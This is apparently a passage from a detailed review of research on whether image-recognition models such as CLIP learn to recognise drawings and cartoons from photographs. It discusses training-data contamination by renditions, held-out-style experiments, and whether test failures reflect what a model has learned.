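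The team used 13,000 of the labelled images to train classifiers and kept 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. They ended up with one classifier for natural images and another for renditions, both based on CLIP. Two quantities matter for a filter like this:

precision = correctly selected images / all selected images

recall = correctly selected images / all images that should have been selected

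They set both classifiers to a precision of 98% on the validation images, so that very few drawings would end up among the photographs. Recall was low as a result, with the first classifier selecting only 41% of the natural images and the second only 35% of the renditions.

With these strict settings, 28.4% of LAION-200M counted as natural and 7.9% as renditions. These images became LAION-Natural (about 57 million images) and LAION-Rendition (about 16 million), and the researchers left out the remaining 63.7%. With the classifiers' default settings, renditions make up 13.9% of LAION-200M, so 7.9% is best read as a lower bound.

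The same classifiers showed that many renditions had remained after the pruning in the earlier experiment. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned their data against all their test sets at once in 2023, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 12 million, were renditions. When they pruned for ImageNet-R alone, they removed only 2.4 million of the 15.7 million clear renditions. CLIP had therefore still been trained on most of the renditions, which makes its 44.8% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch much less surprising.

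The test sets needed cleaning too. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images that the researchers labelled by hand, 859 were renditions, 119 were ambiguous and 22 were natural. Of 1,000 "real" images from DomainNet, 111 were renditions. The researchers ran their strict classifiers on all the test sets and kept only the clear cases, which cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847 and ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 to 34,564.

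### What CLIP can do without drawings

The researchers trained a CLIP model from scratch on LAION-Natural and another on an equally large random sample of LAION-200M. They trained two more on mixtures of the same total size, in which 13 or 16 million renditions replaced some of the natural images. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five styles from DomainNet.

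| Training data (57 million images) | Natural, original | Renditions, original | Natural, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Mixture with 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Mixture with 16 million renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |

On the cleaned test sets, the model trained on natural images alone got 17.8% of the renditions right, and the one trained on the random sample got 39.6%. The first model was slightly better on natural images, so it wasn't worse overall. Cleaning the test sets lowered its score on renditions by four points, because some of its apparent success on art came from photographs that had been mixed in.

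The random sample differs from LAION-Natural in both its renditions and its many ambiguous images, and either could explain its higher score. The mixtures contain renditions but exclude the ambiguous images, and they reach about the same accuracy as the random sample, so adding clear renditions is enough to roughly match it. The ambiguous images probably help as well, because the random sample does nearly as well as the mixtures with a smaller share of clear renditions.

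The researchers repeated the main comparison with training sets of 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. At each size, they divided the accuracy of the model trained on natural images by that of the model trained on a random sample. The ratio stayed around 0.4 for most of the cleaned rendition sets and around or above 1 for the natural ones. More data improved both models, but the model trained on natural images did not catch up on renditions with 14 times as many photographs.

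The models' effective robustness shows a similar pattern. On photographs from unusual sources, all the LAION-trained models were much more accurate than ImageNet-trained networks that matched them on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the model trained on LAION-Natural lost most of that advantage, even though it had trained on about 44 times as many images as ImageNet contains. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* had already traced CLIP's robustness to its training data, without identifying what in the data was responsible. A large part of CLIP's robustness on renditions comes from other renditions in that data.

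But 17.8% is far above the roughly 0.3% that random guessing among DomainNet's 345 classes would give, so the model trained on photographs had learned something that carries over to drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say CLIP generalises slightly across these styles, though much less than people had assumed.

### Adding drawings back

The researchers also varied the share of renditions while keeping the size of the training set fixed. As expected, more renditions improved accuracy on renditions, and more photographs improved accuracy on photographs. They also looked for the mixture with the best combined result, but reported it inconsistently. The best ratio of renditions to natural images is between 1:1 and 3:1 in the figure caption, but between 1:3 and 1:1 in the main text. Only a 1:1 ratio fits both, so either range needs checking against the data before anyone cites it.

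If the first version is right, the training set should contain more drawings than photographs, and if the second is right, it should contain fewer. Either way, the best ratio depends on how much one cares about each kind of image. The researchers gave the two averages equal weight, but someone building a model for street cameras would not weight them equally.

A further experiment kept the set of photographs fixed and added renditions a few at a time. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them. Training on photographs therefore teaches a model something useful about drawings, but the model seems to need some drawings before it can make much use of what it learned. This is consistent with Singer and colleagues' finding that retraining only the later layers of VGG-16 improved its performance on drawings.

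Training on a small number of renditions improved recognition of renditions more than training on a much larger number of photographs did. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, but this benefit soon levelled off.

The 16 million renditions presumably include many drawn dogs captioned as dogs. The model may be learning what drawn dogs look like, or it may be learning how drawings represent objects in general and applying this to what it has learned about dogs from photographs. The second would be a real form of generalisation, but these experiments can't distinguish between the two. Doing so requires training data that contain the style but not the tested objects in that style.

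### The few drawings in ImageNet

The strict classifier also found renditions in ImageNet's training set, despite the instruction to exclude drawings. They make up at least 0.4% of the set, or about 5,000 images, and the default settings give 1.2%, or about 15,000. Some may come from the "comic book" class, since the labelling rule counts stylised book covers as renditions. A drawn dog on a comic's cover would be labelled "comic book", so it would do little to teach a network about drawn dogs.

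To see whether these images matter, Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered ImageNet with a looser version of the classifier for natural images, which left about a million images. They trained some ResNet-50 networks on subsets of these and others on equally large random subsets of the full ImageNet. The two groups showed no significant difference in accuracy on renditions. The looser filter may have let a few renditions through, but the third premise still seems close enough to true for ImageNet as a whole. It may fail for individual classes such as triceratops.

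### How far the result extends

All the CLIP models in these experiments had the same fairly small design, ViT-B/32. The researchers argue that their conclusion should hold for other designs, because earlier work found that models trained on the same data have similar effective robustness whatever their design or training method. This is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it.

The filtering is a more serious limitation. The strict classifier kept only the clearest photographs and discarded more than half of the others. Some of those it rejected, such as a white mug on a white table, may look a little like drawings and might be especially useful for learning to recognise them. If so, a model trained on every photograph in LAION would do better than 17.8% without seeing any drawings. The mixtures can't rule this out, because they show that adding drawings closes the gap but not that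 drawings are the only way to close it.

The filter can also keep images it should have removed. If its 98% precision held for all of LAION-Natural, about 1.1 million images there would not be clear photographs. Any drawings among them would have helped the model, so its score would be even lower with a perfectly clean training set. The researchers also didn't balance the objects in their two collections. Dragons, for example, are presumably much rarer in LAION-Natural than in the random sample.

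The hardest question is what the result implies for current encoders. PE-core G trained on about 95 times as many images as LAION-Natural contains, and has a much larger network. Nobody has published a version of it trained without drawings. One could extrapolate from the smaller models, but the answer depends heavily on the method:

- On the cleaned sets, the photo-trained CLIP had 0.45 times the accuracy of the CLIP trained on the random sample. Applying that ratio to PE-core G's 96.5% on ImageNet-R gives 43%.
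- The odds of a correct answer, *p* / (1 − *p*), were about three times lower for the photo-trained CLIP. Dividing PE-core G's odds by the same factor gives 90%.

Neither figure is a serious prediction, and both apply an average over seven test sets to just one of them. The ratio of accuracies can't stay constant forever, because a model at 96.5% has almost no room to improve, unlike one at 43%. The second method has somewhat more support, since effective robustness uses the same scale. But it assumes that the gap in odds stays the same as models grow, which nobody has tested at this size. The experiments make it very likely that drawings in PE-core G's training data account for some of its score, but they don't show whether that contribution is 6 points or 53.

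### When the training data are secret

Anyone with enough computing power can search open data such as LAION for near-copies of the test images and estimate how many training images share their style. *Perception Encoder* names two large collections, JFT-3B and WebLI, that are internal to Google, so outsiders can't run these checks on models trained on those collections.

It is safest to assume that a model trained on unfiltered web images has seen every common style. If its data resemble LAION-200M, at least one image in thirteen is a rendition. In a collection of 5.4 billion images, that would be over 400 million renditions, though the true share could be quite different because developers select their data in different ways.

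New drawings, like the ones Piekniewski made, avoid sample contamination as long as nobody has put them online. Style contamination is still possible, because the model may have trained on other pencil sketches.

If a model that matches images with captions reliably matches woodcuts with the word "woodcut" and etchings with "etching", it has almost certainly trained on examples of both. Failure to match them doesn't show that the styles were absent from training, because the model may have seen thousands of woodcuts whose captions mention only the subject.

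Testers can compare common styles with rare ones. If a model recognises 95% of objects in clipart but only 50% in a style that hardly exists online, a plausible explanation is that it saw more clipart in training. The rare style may also be harder to recognise, so the comparison needs human scores and images of the same objects in both styles. Even a style invented for the test will share outlines or flat colours with familiar ones, so it is only partly new.

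A model can show high effective robustness on art either because it trained on art or because it learned to generalise from photographs alone. The experiments with LAION-Natural suggest that the first explanation is probably right, so a high score is also a warning sign. But treating the score as evidence of contamination assumes that no model has learned to generalise from photographs alone, which is what researchers use the test to find out.

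Even a published list of a model's training images may not show whether cartoons influenced its training. IronViT trained on fewer than 100 million images and scored 94.1% on ImageNet-R. It learned to reproduce the features of larger "teacher" encoders, including PE-core and DINOv3, and it used the part of PE-core that processes captions. Such a model could gain an ability to recognise cartoons from its teachers even if all its own training images were photographs, so a check of the third premise has to cover the teachers' data as well.

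Developers could answer much of the question by publishing the share of renditions in a random sample of their data. This would not take much time or computing power. At the speed Mayilvahanan and colleagues report, labelling their 19,000 images took one person about 19 to 25 hours, and each classifier took about two hours to train on a data-centre graphics processor.

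## How far training on other styles helps with an unseen one

The LAION experiments did not show whether a model that recognises a sketched dog has learned only what drawn dogs look like or how drawings in general relate to photographs. Researchers can test this by leaving out of the training data either all images in the test style or just the images of the tested objects in that style.

### Unseen styles and unseen pairings

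Suppose a model trains on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats, and then has to label a sketch of a dog. The sketched dog is an unseen pairing of a familiar object and a familiar style, and researchers call success on it compositional generalisation. If the training data had contained no sketches, sketches would be an unseen style, and success would be domain generalisation. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a study of image generators, includes every attribute value somewhere in training so that it tests new pairings rather than new values.

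An unseen pairing ought to be easier than an unseen style. In the simplest case, a model's internal features *f* are a sum of one part for the object and one for the style:

*f*(dog, sketch) = *f*(dog) + *f*(sketch)

The features of a sketched dog then follow from three kinds of picture that the model has seen:

*f*(sketched dog) = *f*(photographed dog) + *f*(sketched cat) − *f*(photographed cat)

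In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) prove that when features add up like this, a model needs only two pairings per value to get all the others right. They also trained networks on simple images, such as coloured digits, to see when such features develop. More images of the same pairings did not help with new ones, but a wider variety of pairings did. Features from CLIP and DINO, models pretrained on large collections, did better than chance on new pairings but were far from perfect. The experiments combined properties such as colour and shape, so they don't show that drawing styles add up this way.

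*Geometric and Textural Augmentation for Domain Gap Reduction* (Liu, Yang and Hall, 2022) divides style into texture and geometry. Liu and colleagues assume that texture is independent of the object, so charcoal looks much the same on a cat and a dog. Geometry depends on the object being drawn. For example, painters make people look stronger by enlarging the body relative to the head and limbs, but this doesn't show how to distort a teapot. Liu and colleagues computed the distortions that turn one picture of an object into another of the same class. These distortions were similar within a class but very different between classes. Sketches of cats may therefore teach a model about pencil lines without teaching it how artists distort giraffes.

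### Four training mixtures

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of generalisation by training small CLIP models from scratch. The photographs came mainly from ImageNet, with captions assembled from their original titles, tags and descriptions. The other styles came from DomainNet, which has no captions, so the researchers wrote captions such as "a sketch of a dog" or "an image of a dog".

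They set aside 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes, including lion, banana, saxophone and traffic light. With sketches as the test style, the four training mixtures were:

- photographs only;
- photographs and the four other styles, but no sketches;
- photographs and sketches of the 330 remaining classes;
- photographs, the four other styles and sketches of the 330 remaining classes.

The photographs covered all 345 classes, including the 15 used for testing. The test images were always sketches of those 15, but the model chose among all 345 names, so the other 330 were always wrong answers. The researchers removed images from the mixtures to keep their total sizes comparable, though the photographs-only set was slightly smaller, and kept the proportions of the classes within each style as stable as they could. For an upper bound, they also trained models on sketches of the 15 classes.

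They repeated this with each of the other styles as the test style. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Test style | Photographs only | Other styles added | 330 classes in the test style added | Both added | Both, plus the 15 tested classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 20.3 | 27.4 | 17.1 | 27.6 | 36.6 |
| Infographics | 11.8 | 13.6 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 18.8 |
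| Paintings | 34.1 | 33.8 | 31.4 | 34.6 | 41.8 |
| Quickdraw | 0.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 51.5 |
| Sketches | 19.5 | 30.1 | 19.2 | 28.1 | 44.3 |

Adding clipart, infographics, paintings and doodles to a model's training raised its score on DomainNet's sketches, which it had never trained on, from 19.5% to 30.1%. That is 43% of the gain from training on sketches of the tested objects themselves, which raised the score to 44.3%. The gain from training on other styles was similar when clipart was the unseen style, but small for infographics and absent for paintings. Paintings often contain about as much detail as photographs, so other styles may have had little to add.

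When the researchers added other styles one at a time to a training set of photographs and some sketches, clipart and paintings gave most of the improvement on sketches. Infographics and doodles helped little or made results slightly worse. Sketches were in turn the most useful addition for recognising clipart. A sketch is therefore only partly new to a model trained on clipart, even if its training data contain no sketches.

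### Why seeing some sketches may not help

Surprisingly, in the two columns where the model had seen 330 classes in the test style, accuracy on unseen sketches was 28.1% with sketches of these classes and 30.1% without them. The difference is only two points and each figure averages three training runs, so it is safer to conclude that the extra sketches didn't help, rather than that they reduced accuracy.

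Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut, treating every sketch as one of the classes that had sketches in the training data. Suppose that a lion's shape adds 4 points to "lion" and 3 to "tiger", and that the look of a sketch adds 2 points to every class that had sketches in training. If the training data included sketches of tigers but not lions, a sketched lion gets 4 points for "lion" and 5 for "tiger".

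To test this, the researchers replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch of objects not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles in the mixture, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them. The new sketches also came from a different collection and covered different classes, so the swap changed more than the overlap with the answers. In another experiment, the researchers kept the sketches from outside the answer list and gradually removed the others. Accuracy rose at nearly every step, which is better evidence for the shortcut.

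However, the model that scored 36.9% may still have learned the shortcut of associating sketches with the outside classes. The test would not have shown this because the names of those classes were not available as answers. Adding them would show how much of the improvement depends on the answer list. Until someone does that, 36.9% is a favourable estimate of how well the model handles unseen pairings, and 28.1% is more realistic for a task that mixes familiar and unfamiliar sketches.

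Even 36.9% is below the upper bound. When the researchers gradually added training sketches of the 15 classes, accuracy rose roughly in line with the number added. The model needed the full set to reach its best score, despite also training on sketches of other classes.

The same shortcut affects ordinary classifiers, which train on labels instead of captions. They scored 27.4% on sketches after training on the other styles, 22.2% when sketches of the 330 classes were added, and 30.1% when sketches of outside classes were added instead. But training on some sketches is not always worse than training on none. With a different training objective, SigLIP, CLIP scored 26.1% without sketches and 27.5% with some. With CC12M, a web collection of about 10 million images, the scores were 51.2% and 51.7%.

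Kempf and colleagues attribute the CC12M result to style contamination, since that collection contains many sketches and clipart images. The supposedly photographs-only model trained on it already scored 48.3%, while the model trained mainly on ImageNet photographs reached 44.3% even when its training data included the other styles and sketches of the tested objects.

They also suggest a new explanation for why, in the earlier experiment, deleting close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from LAION lowered CLIP's score by only about five points. CLIP may have combined the remaining drawing styles with objects it had learned from other images. They say this needs more analysis, and the deletion probably also left some less similar drawings of the tested objects.

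### The Quickdraw failure

When doodles were the test style, the model trained on all the other styles and on doodles of 330 classes correctly identified 50.7% of doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% from the 15 classes it hadn't seen as doodles. It scored 4.8% when trained without any doodles. Doodles are crude, but 50.7% accuracy with 345 classes shows that they contain enough information for the model to recognise many of them.

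The researchers first suspected that their captions, half of which named the style, might have encouraged the model to keep doodles apart from other pictures. They trained the model again with captions that said only "image" or "picture". Its final features for doodles moved closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

They then compared how the network processes different styles on the way to those final features. For each class in each style, they estimated how much the score for that class would change if they switched off a given neuron, one of the network's small computing units. They kept the most influential 10% in each layer and linked each one to the three earlier neurons that affected it most. They call the resulting network of neurons a circuit, and measured how similar the circuits for a class were across styles:

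node overlap = neurons in both circuits / neurons in either circuit

Doodles shared fewer neurons with other styles than those styles shared with each other. On a second measure, which also takes the connections between neurons into account and runs from 0 to 1, doodles scored 0.218 and the other styles averaged 0.268. In the middle layers, the features for doodles were also the least similar to those for other styles. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the network learned a largely separate way of processing doodles. This works for the classes that appeared as doodles in training, but it can't use what the network learned about the other 15 classes, which appeared only in other styles.

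This account fits the results, and the experiment with generic captions shows that similar final features are not enough. But the account rests mainly on comparing one style that failed badly with a few that did better, and the difference in circuit similarity is modest. The researchers did not test whether making the network share more of its circuits improves generalisation. Limited sharing may have caused the failure, or the unusual look of doodles may have caused both the limited sharing and the failure.

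The shortcut may also explain the Quickdraw failure. Doodles look very alike, so a model may learn especially easily that a doodle always shows one of the 330 familiar classes. The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 10.1% without any doodles in training to 0.7% with them, which is what the shortcut would produce. The experiment with outside classes used only sketches, so it doesn't show how much of the Quickdraw failure the shortcut caused.

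*Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (2025) reports low accuracy for every method it tested on the Quickdraw doodles, and questions whether such extreme images represent a realistic change of style. People drew these doodles in 20 seconds, so a model's failure on them is poor evidence of how it would do on a careful cel-shaded render.

### Drawings without labels

In an earlier experiment, *SketchTransfer* (2020), Lamb, Ozair and colleagues tested what a model can learn from unlabelled drawings. They noted that people can follow cartoons and films such as *Toy Story* without special training. They trained small networks on labelled CIFAR-10 photographs and 90,000 unlabelled Quickdraw doodles, then tested them on other doodles. There were nine classes, so guessing would score 11%.

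A plain network trained only on the photographs scored 23.3%. The best network trained only on photographs scored 38.7%, using techniques that discourage overfitting. With the unlabelled doodles, the best result was 58.9%, compared with 87.3% for a network trained on labelled doodles. One of the methods behind the 58.9% trains a second network to tell photographs from doodles by their features, while the main network learns features that make this difficult. Another discourages the classifier from changing its answer when the image changes slightly.

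Most of the improvement was on birds, cats, dogs, frogs and horses. The network trained only on photographs was already best at planes, ships and trucks. Even with the doodles, the network confused cats with dogs. Lamb and colleagues point out that ear shape is often the only clear difference between the two in a doodle.

The unlabelled doodles included the tested objects, such as cats, so neither the style nor its pairing with those objects was new to these networks. The results are old and the networks were small, but the gap between 38.7% and 58.9% shows why it matters whether a model had access to unlabelled images in the test style.

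### Holding out a style after pretraining

The usual way to test a model on an unseen style is to train it on all but one of the styles in a collection, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each style. Li and colleagues introduced PACS, the best-known collection for this, in 2017. It has 9,991 images of seven classes in four styles, and *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) still lists it among the common benchmarks.

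PACS is too small to train a large network from scratch, so researchers start from one already trained on other data, which in the original work was ImageNet. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the final score comes from this starting point. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained either its last layer or the whole network on three of the four styles. The table gives accuracy on the fourth, in per cent.

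| Style left out | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| Art painting | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Cartoon | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| Sketch | 45.9 | 77.1 |

On photographs, retraining the whole network on art gained nothing, because the network had already learned what it needed from ImageNet. Holding out photographs is therefore not a real test of an unseen style. On cartoons and sketches, retraining the whole network raised accuracy by 27 and 31 points respectively, so training on the other styles helped a great deal. Yu and colleagues recommend starting from random weights or from a network trained without labels. Their objection to pretraining with labels applies much less to the cartoon and sketch tests than to the photo test, provided the starting network was in fact trained on ImageNet.

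Many researchers now start from CLIP instead, in which case the objection applies to cartoons too. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) used a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. It scored 97.0% on PACS without any further training, and a model that had also trained on the test style scored 97.2%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Ordinary retraining on the three other styles reduced accuracy to 85.2%, presumably because the model lost some of what it had learned from the web. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) calls PACS nearly saturated.

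DomainNet has more room for improvement, but an average over all its images can hide where a method succeeds. Teterwak and colleagues therefore split the test images by how closely the original CLIP had matched each one to a caption naming its class. On the well-matched DomainNet images, CLIPood, a leading method, scored 78.9%, and a model trained on the test style scored 81.6%. On the poorly matched images, CLIPood scored 33.9% and the model trained on the test style scored 48.8%.

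Part of this drop must come from the images themselves, since even the model trained on the test style did much worse on the second group. But CLIPood reached 97% of that model's accuracy on the well-matched images and only 69% on the others. The researchers conclude that current methods mainly preserve what the model learned in pretraining, and that training on other styles adds few features that carry over to a new one.

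Another approach is to try to make CLIP forget a style. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained it to produce features for DomainNet images that a second network could not distinguish from its features for random noise. They also kept training CLIP on 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Its accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% on its doodles.

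It is doubtful whether CLIP had forgotten how to recognise sketches in general, since its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 32.3% to 30.7%. Its accuracy on DomainNet's "real" images fell further, from 80.5% to 73.3%, so the procedure seems to have damaged what CLIP knew about DomainNet more than what it knew about any one style. Son and colleagues use the resulting model to approximate one that has never seen these styles, because retraining CLIP without them would cost too much.

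Generated training images raise the same problem. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) describes networks trained on 20 DomainNet "real" images per class, plus generated images whose prompts named both the object and the test style. The networks improved considerably on clipart, paintings and sketches, but only a little on Quickdraw. The paper describes these styles as completely unseen in training. That is true of DomainNet's own clipart, but the networks had trained on generated clipart of the tested objects, so both the style and its pairing with those objects were familiar.

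### Degrees of generalisation

What a pass on a cartoon test supports depends on the closest thing in the model's training data, including any pretraining:

1. **Labelled drawings of the same objects in the same style.** A pass shows that the model can recognise new drawings of a familiar kind. This is no more demanding than recognising new photographs after training on photographs.
2. **The same drawings without labels.** The model has connected names it learned from photographs to drawings that it had seen but could not name.
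3. **Drawings of other objects in the same style.** A pass shows that the model can combine a known style with a known object. The evidence is stronger if the possible answers include the classes it has seen in that style.
4. **Drawings in related styles only.** The model can transfer what it knows between styles, but only across the distance between the test style and the nearest one in training. Sketches after clipart are a smaller step than sketches after photographs.
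5. **Photographs only.** A pass supports the original claim that a model can learn an object from photographs well enough to recognise it in a drawing.

In the last three cases, the score has to be compared with that of a similar model trained on less. The same kind of model scored 19.5% on sketches without training on other styles and 30.1% with it, which is evidence that the other styles help. The 19.5% is also evidence of the fifth kind, since guessing would score about 0.3%, although a few stray drawings among the photographs could have contributed.

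For most web-trained models, nobody can say which case applies. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) counts how often objects appear, separately and together, in CLIP's training data, but leaves out style because its method could not count it reliably. Without a count of styles or a filtered training set, passing a test on a common cartoon style supports only the first claim.

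## What a failure shows about the model

A model that mislabels a cartoon may not have learned the object's category, or it may have learned it and failed for some other reason. The fourth premise of the cartoon argument is that the score reflects what the model has learned, which rules out other reasons. Networks trained only on photographs are the best models for examining this premise, because they fail often and their exposure to cartoons during training is known.

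### Ten objects and a new readout

Kubilius, Kar and colleagues (2018), in *Can Deep Neural Networks Rival Human Ability to Generalize*, compared people with ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used six image sets, each with 12 images for each of ten categories: bear, elephant, person, car, dog, apple, plane, chair, zebra and bird. One realistic set contained photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO collection, and another contained 3D models pasted onto random photographic backgrounds. The other four sets contained paintings, sketches, cartoons and line drawings from free online sources.

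People on Mechanical Turk saw an image for 100 milliseconds and then chose between two category names. About ten people responded to each image. To test the network, the researchers discarded its own readout, with its 1,000 ImageNet labels, and recorded the features **f** that the layer before it produced for each image. They then trained a new linear readout, which gives each category *k* a score

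*y*ₖ = **w**ₖ·**f** + *b*ₖ

where training sets the weights **w**ₖ and the constant *b*ₖ. They converted the ten scores into a choice between two categories at a time, to match the human task.

One readout was trained only on realistic images and another on images from all the sets. Both were trained on 33 images per category, so the second did not have more training data. With the realistic readout, the network did worse than people on sketches, cartoons and line drawings. It also did worse on paintings unless the training images included COCO photographs. With the readout trained on all styles, the network matched or slightly exceeded people on every style.

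Kubilius and colleagues also blurred, swirled and shuffled the realistic images. With a readout trained only on undistorted images, the network matched people on most of these distortions, though people did better on blur. People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to close to chance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

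### What the new readout proves

The experiment shows that the network's features contained enough information to tell the ten categories apart in every style. Only the readout changed, so the realistic readout must have caused much of the original failure.

Suppose, for example, that one feature responds to fur and another to pointed ears. Fur is the more reliable sign of a cat in the training photographs, so the readout gives "cat" 5 points for fur and 1 for ears. A drawn cat has only the ears, so "cat" gets 1 point and the model labels the drawing "comic book", which gets 3 points for the look of ink. A readout trained on drawings as well might give "cat" 4 points for ears, and would then label the same drawing "cat" from the same features.

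The result does not show that the network would recognise drawings unaided, because the second readout was trained on labelled drawings of the same ten categories. It also does not show that the useful features were related to what the network learned about photographed dogs. ResNet-152 describes each image with 2,048 numbers, and a readout trained on that many may find regularities in drawings that played no part in recognising photographs. Training the same readout on the features of an untrained network would help to test this. If that readout did nearly as well, ImageNet training would have contributed little to the result. Kubilius and colleagues report no such comparison.

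They warn that the task was easy, with ten categories and only two options at a time. A network that always ranked the right category third out of ten, and chose whichever option it scored higher, would still choose correctly in seven of the nine pairings, or 78%. They suggest that free naming, or an image-by-image comparison of errors, might reveal differences that their test missed. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, made a detailed comparison of this sort between humans, monkeys and networks.

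Later work supports the idea that the information is present but in a different form. Singer and colleagues found that in the later layers of VGG-16, the features for drawings and sketches increasingly clustered together, away from those for photographs. To test whether the network was treating every drawing as the same meaningless picture, they showed 742 people three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Objects that people judged similar tended to have similar features in the network, even for drawings and sketches in the late layers, though the match was weaker than for photographs. Singer and colleagues concluded that the features for drawings had shifted without losing their meaning, and that the misclassifications had more to do with "read-out" than with representation.

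When Singer and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on drawings, they changed its last three convolutional layers as well as the layers after them, so the experiment doesn't show that the final read-out alone was at fault. The most useful features may also be in earlier layers. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that, across six datasets, classifiers trained on features from earlier layers generally had better out-of-distribution accuracy than those trained on features from the last layer. When Pajot and colleagues matched photographs with line drawings and geometric cartoons, the last layer was the best one in only 49% of the networks. A researcher who retrains only the final read-out may therefore underestimate what a network has learned. But trying every layer and reporting the best one can exaggerate it, unless the researcher picks the layer using one set of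 drawings and tests it on another.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long dealt with the same problem in infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows their distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when tested). For example, babies stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so when they drop their toys, the cause may be poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity.

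Firestone argues that tests should impose human limits on machines, impose machine limits on people, or adapt the task to each. One machine limit is the fixed list of labels. Some networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", which seems less absurd given that they can't answer "black and white bars". Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns and made them choose among ImageNet labels too. People picked the network's label more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes their analysis, but its reanalysis also found agreement above chance.

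The same limit applies to cartoons, such as when ResNet-50 classifies one as "comic book". Firestone points out that one person might call Michelangelo's *David* a man and another might call it marble, even though their vision differs little.

Some failures remain even when the test is fair. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone's example for machines is a set of simple images, each showing two shapes that are either the same or different. Nine convolutional networks stayed at or near chance on these problems. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. The images were simple and there were only two possible answers, so the test is unlikely to explain the failures.

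Firestone's treatment of texture bias is less convincing. He writes that training on Stylized-ImageNet shows that CNNs can classify by shape and that their original training never required it. That is a fair point about the networks' design, but the cartoon argument is about a particular trained network, and retraining changes its weights. Firestone says that English speakers who don't understand Mandarin lack the relevant knowledge, although they could presumably learn it. By the same standard, a network that recognises drawings only after retraining on drawings did not have that ability before.

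The meaning of a failure depends on how much of the model an experimenter must change to correct it. Grouping the labels for 100 dog breeds under "dog" changes nothing inside the network, so if the model then succeeds, it could already distinguish dogs from other things in the images. If it succeeds with a newly trained readout, the network already contained the information, but the training added knowledge of how to use it. Retraining earlier layers can create features that the network never had.

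Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They note that people who study language models readily question whether a success shows competence, but much less often question whether a failure shows a lack of it. They call always reading failure as incompetence "auxiliary oversight". In one of their examples, which tested whether language models track grammar, asking a model which of two sentences was better English often gave worse results than checking which sentence it assigned a higher probability. The closest equivalent for images is to check, without asking for a label, whether the model's features for a drawn cat are closer to those for photographed cats than to those for photographed dogs, much as Pajot and colleagues did.

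Their definition doesn't specify what counts as ideal conditions. ResNet-152 was competent at recognising ten drawn objects if those conditions can include a readout trained on labelled drawings, but it may not have been if they can include only a better list of answers.

Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, summarise Firestone's case for fair comparisons, but think the main problem is that researchers often don't know which human abilities a model of vision has to share. They give visual illusions as an example. Some people don't see certain illusions, so it is unclear whether a network that doesn't see them has failed.

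Recognising a cartoon mouse with ears as big as its head may be part of knowing what a mouse is, or it may depend on knowing how cartoonists draw mice. If it depends on knowing how they are drawn, a network could fail under fair conditions and still have learned what a mouse is. An accurate outline is a safer test because it keeps the real animal's proportions. Whoever runs the test should decide what success requires before seeing the results.

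*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the distinction as protection against both reading human-like tendencies into a model too easily and dismissing an ability because the model doesn't show it in a human way.

### Six explanations and how to test them

A failure on a stylised image has at least six possible explanations. The table gives a control for each and the result to expect if that explanation is correct.

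| Explanation | Control | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The image is ambiguous | Ask new viewers to name it without seeing the original photograph | They miss the same images as the model |
| The labels are too fine | Add up the shares of all labels for the same kind of object, for drawings and photographs alike | Accuracy rises much more on drawings than on photographs |
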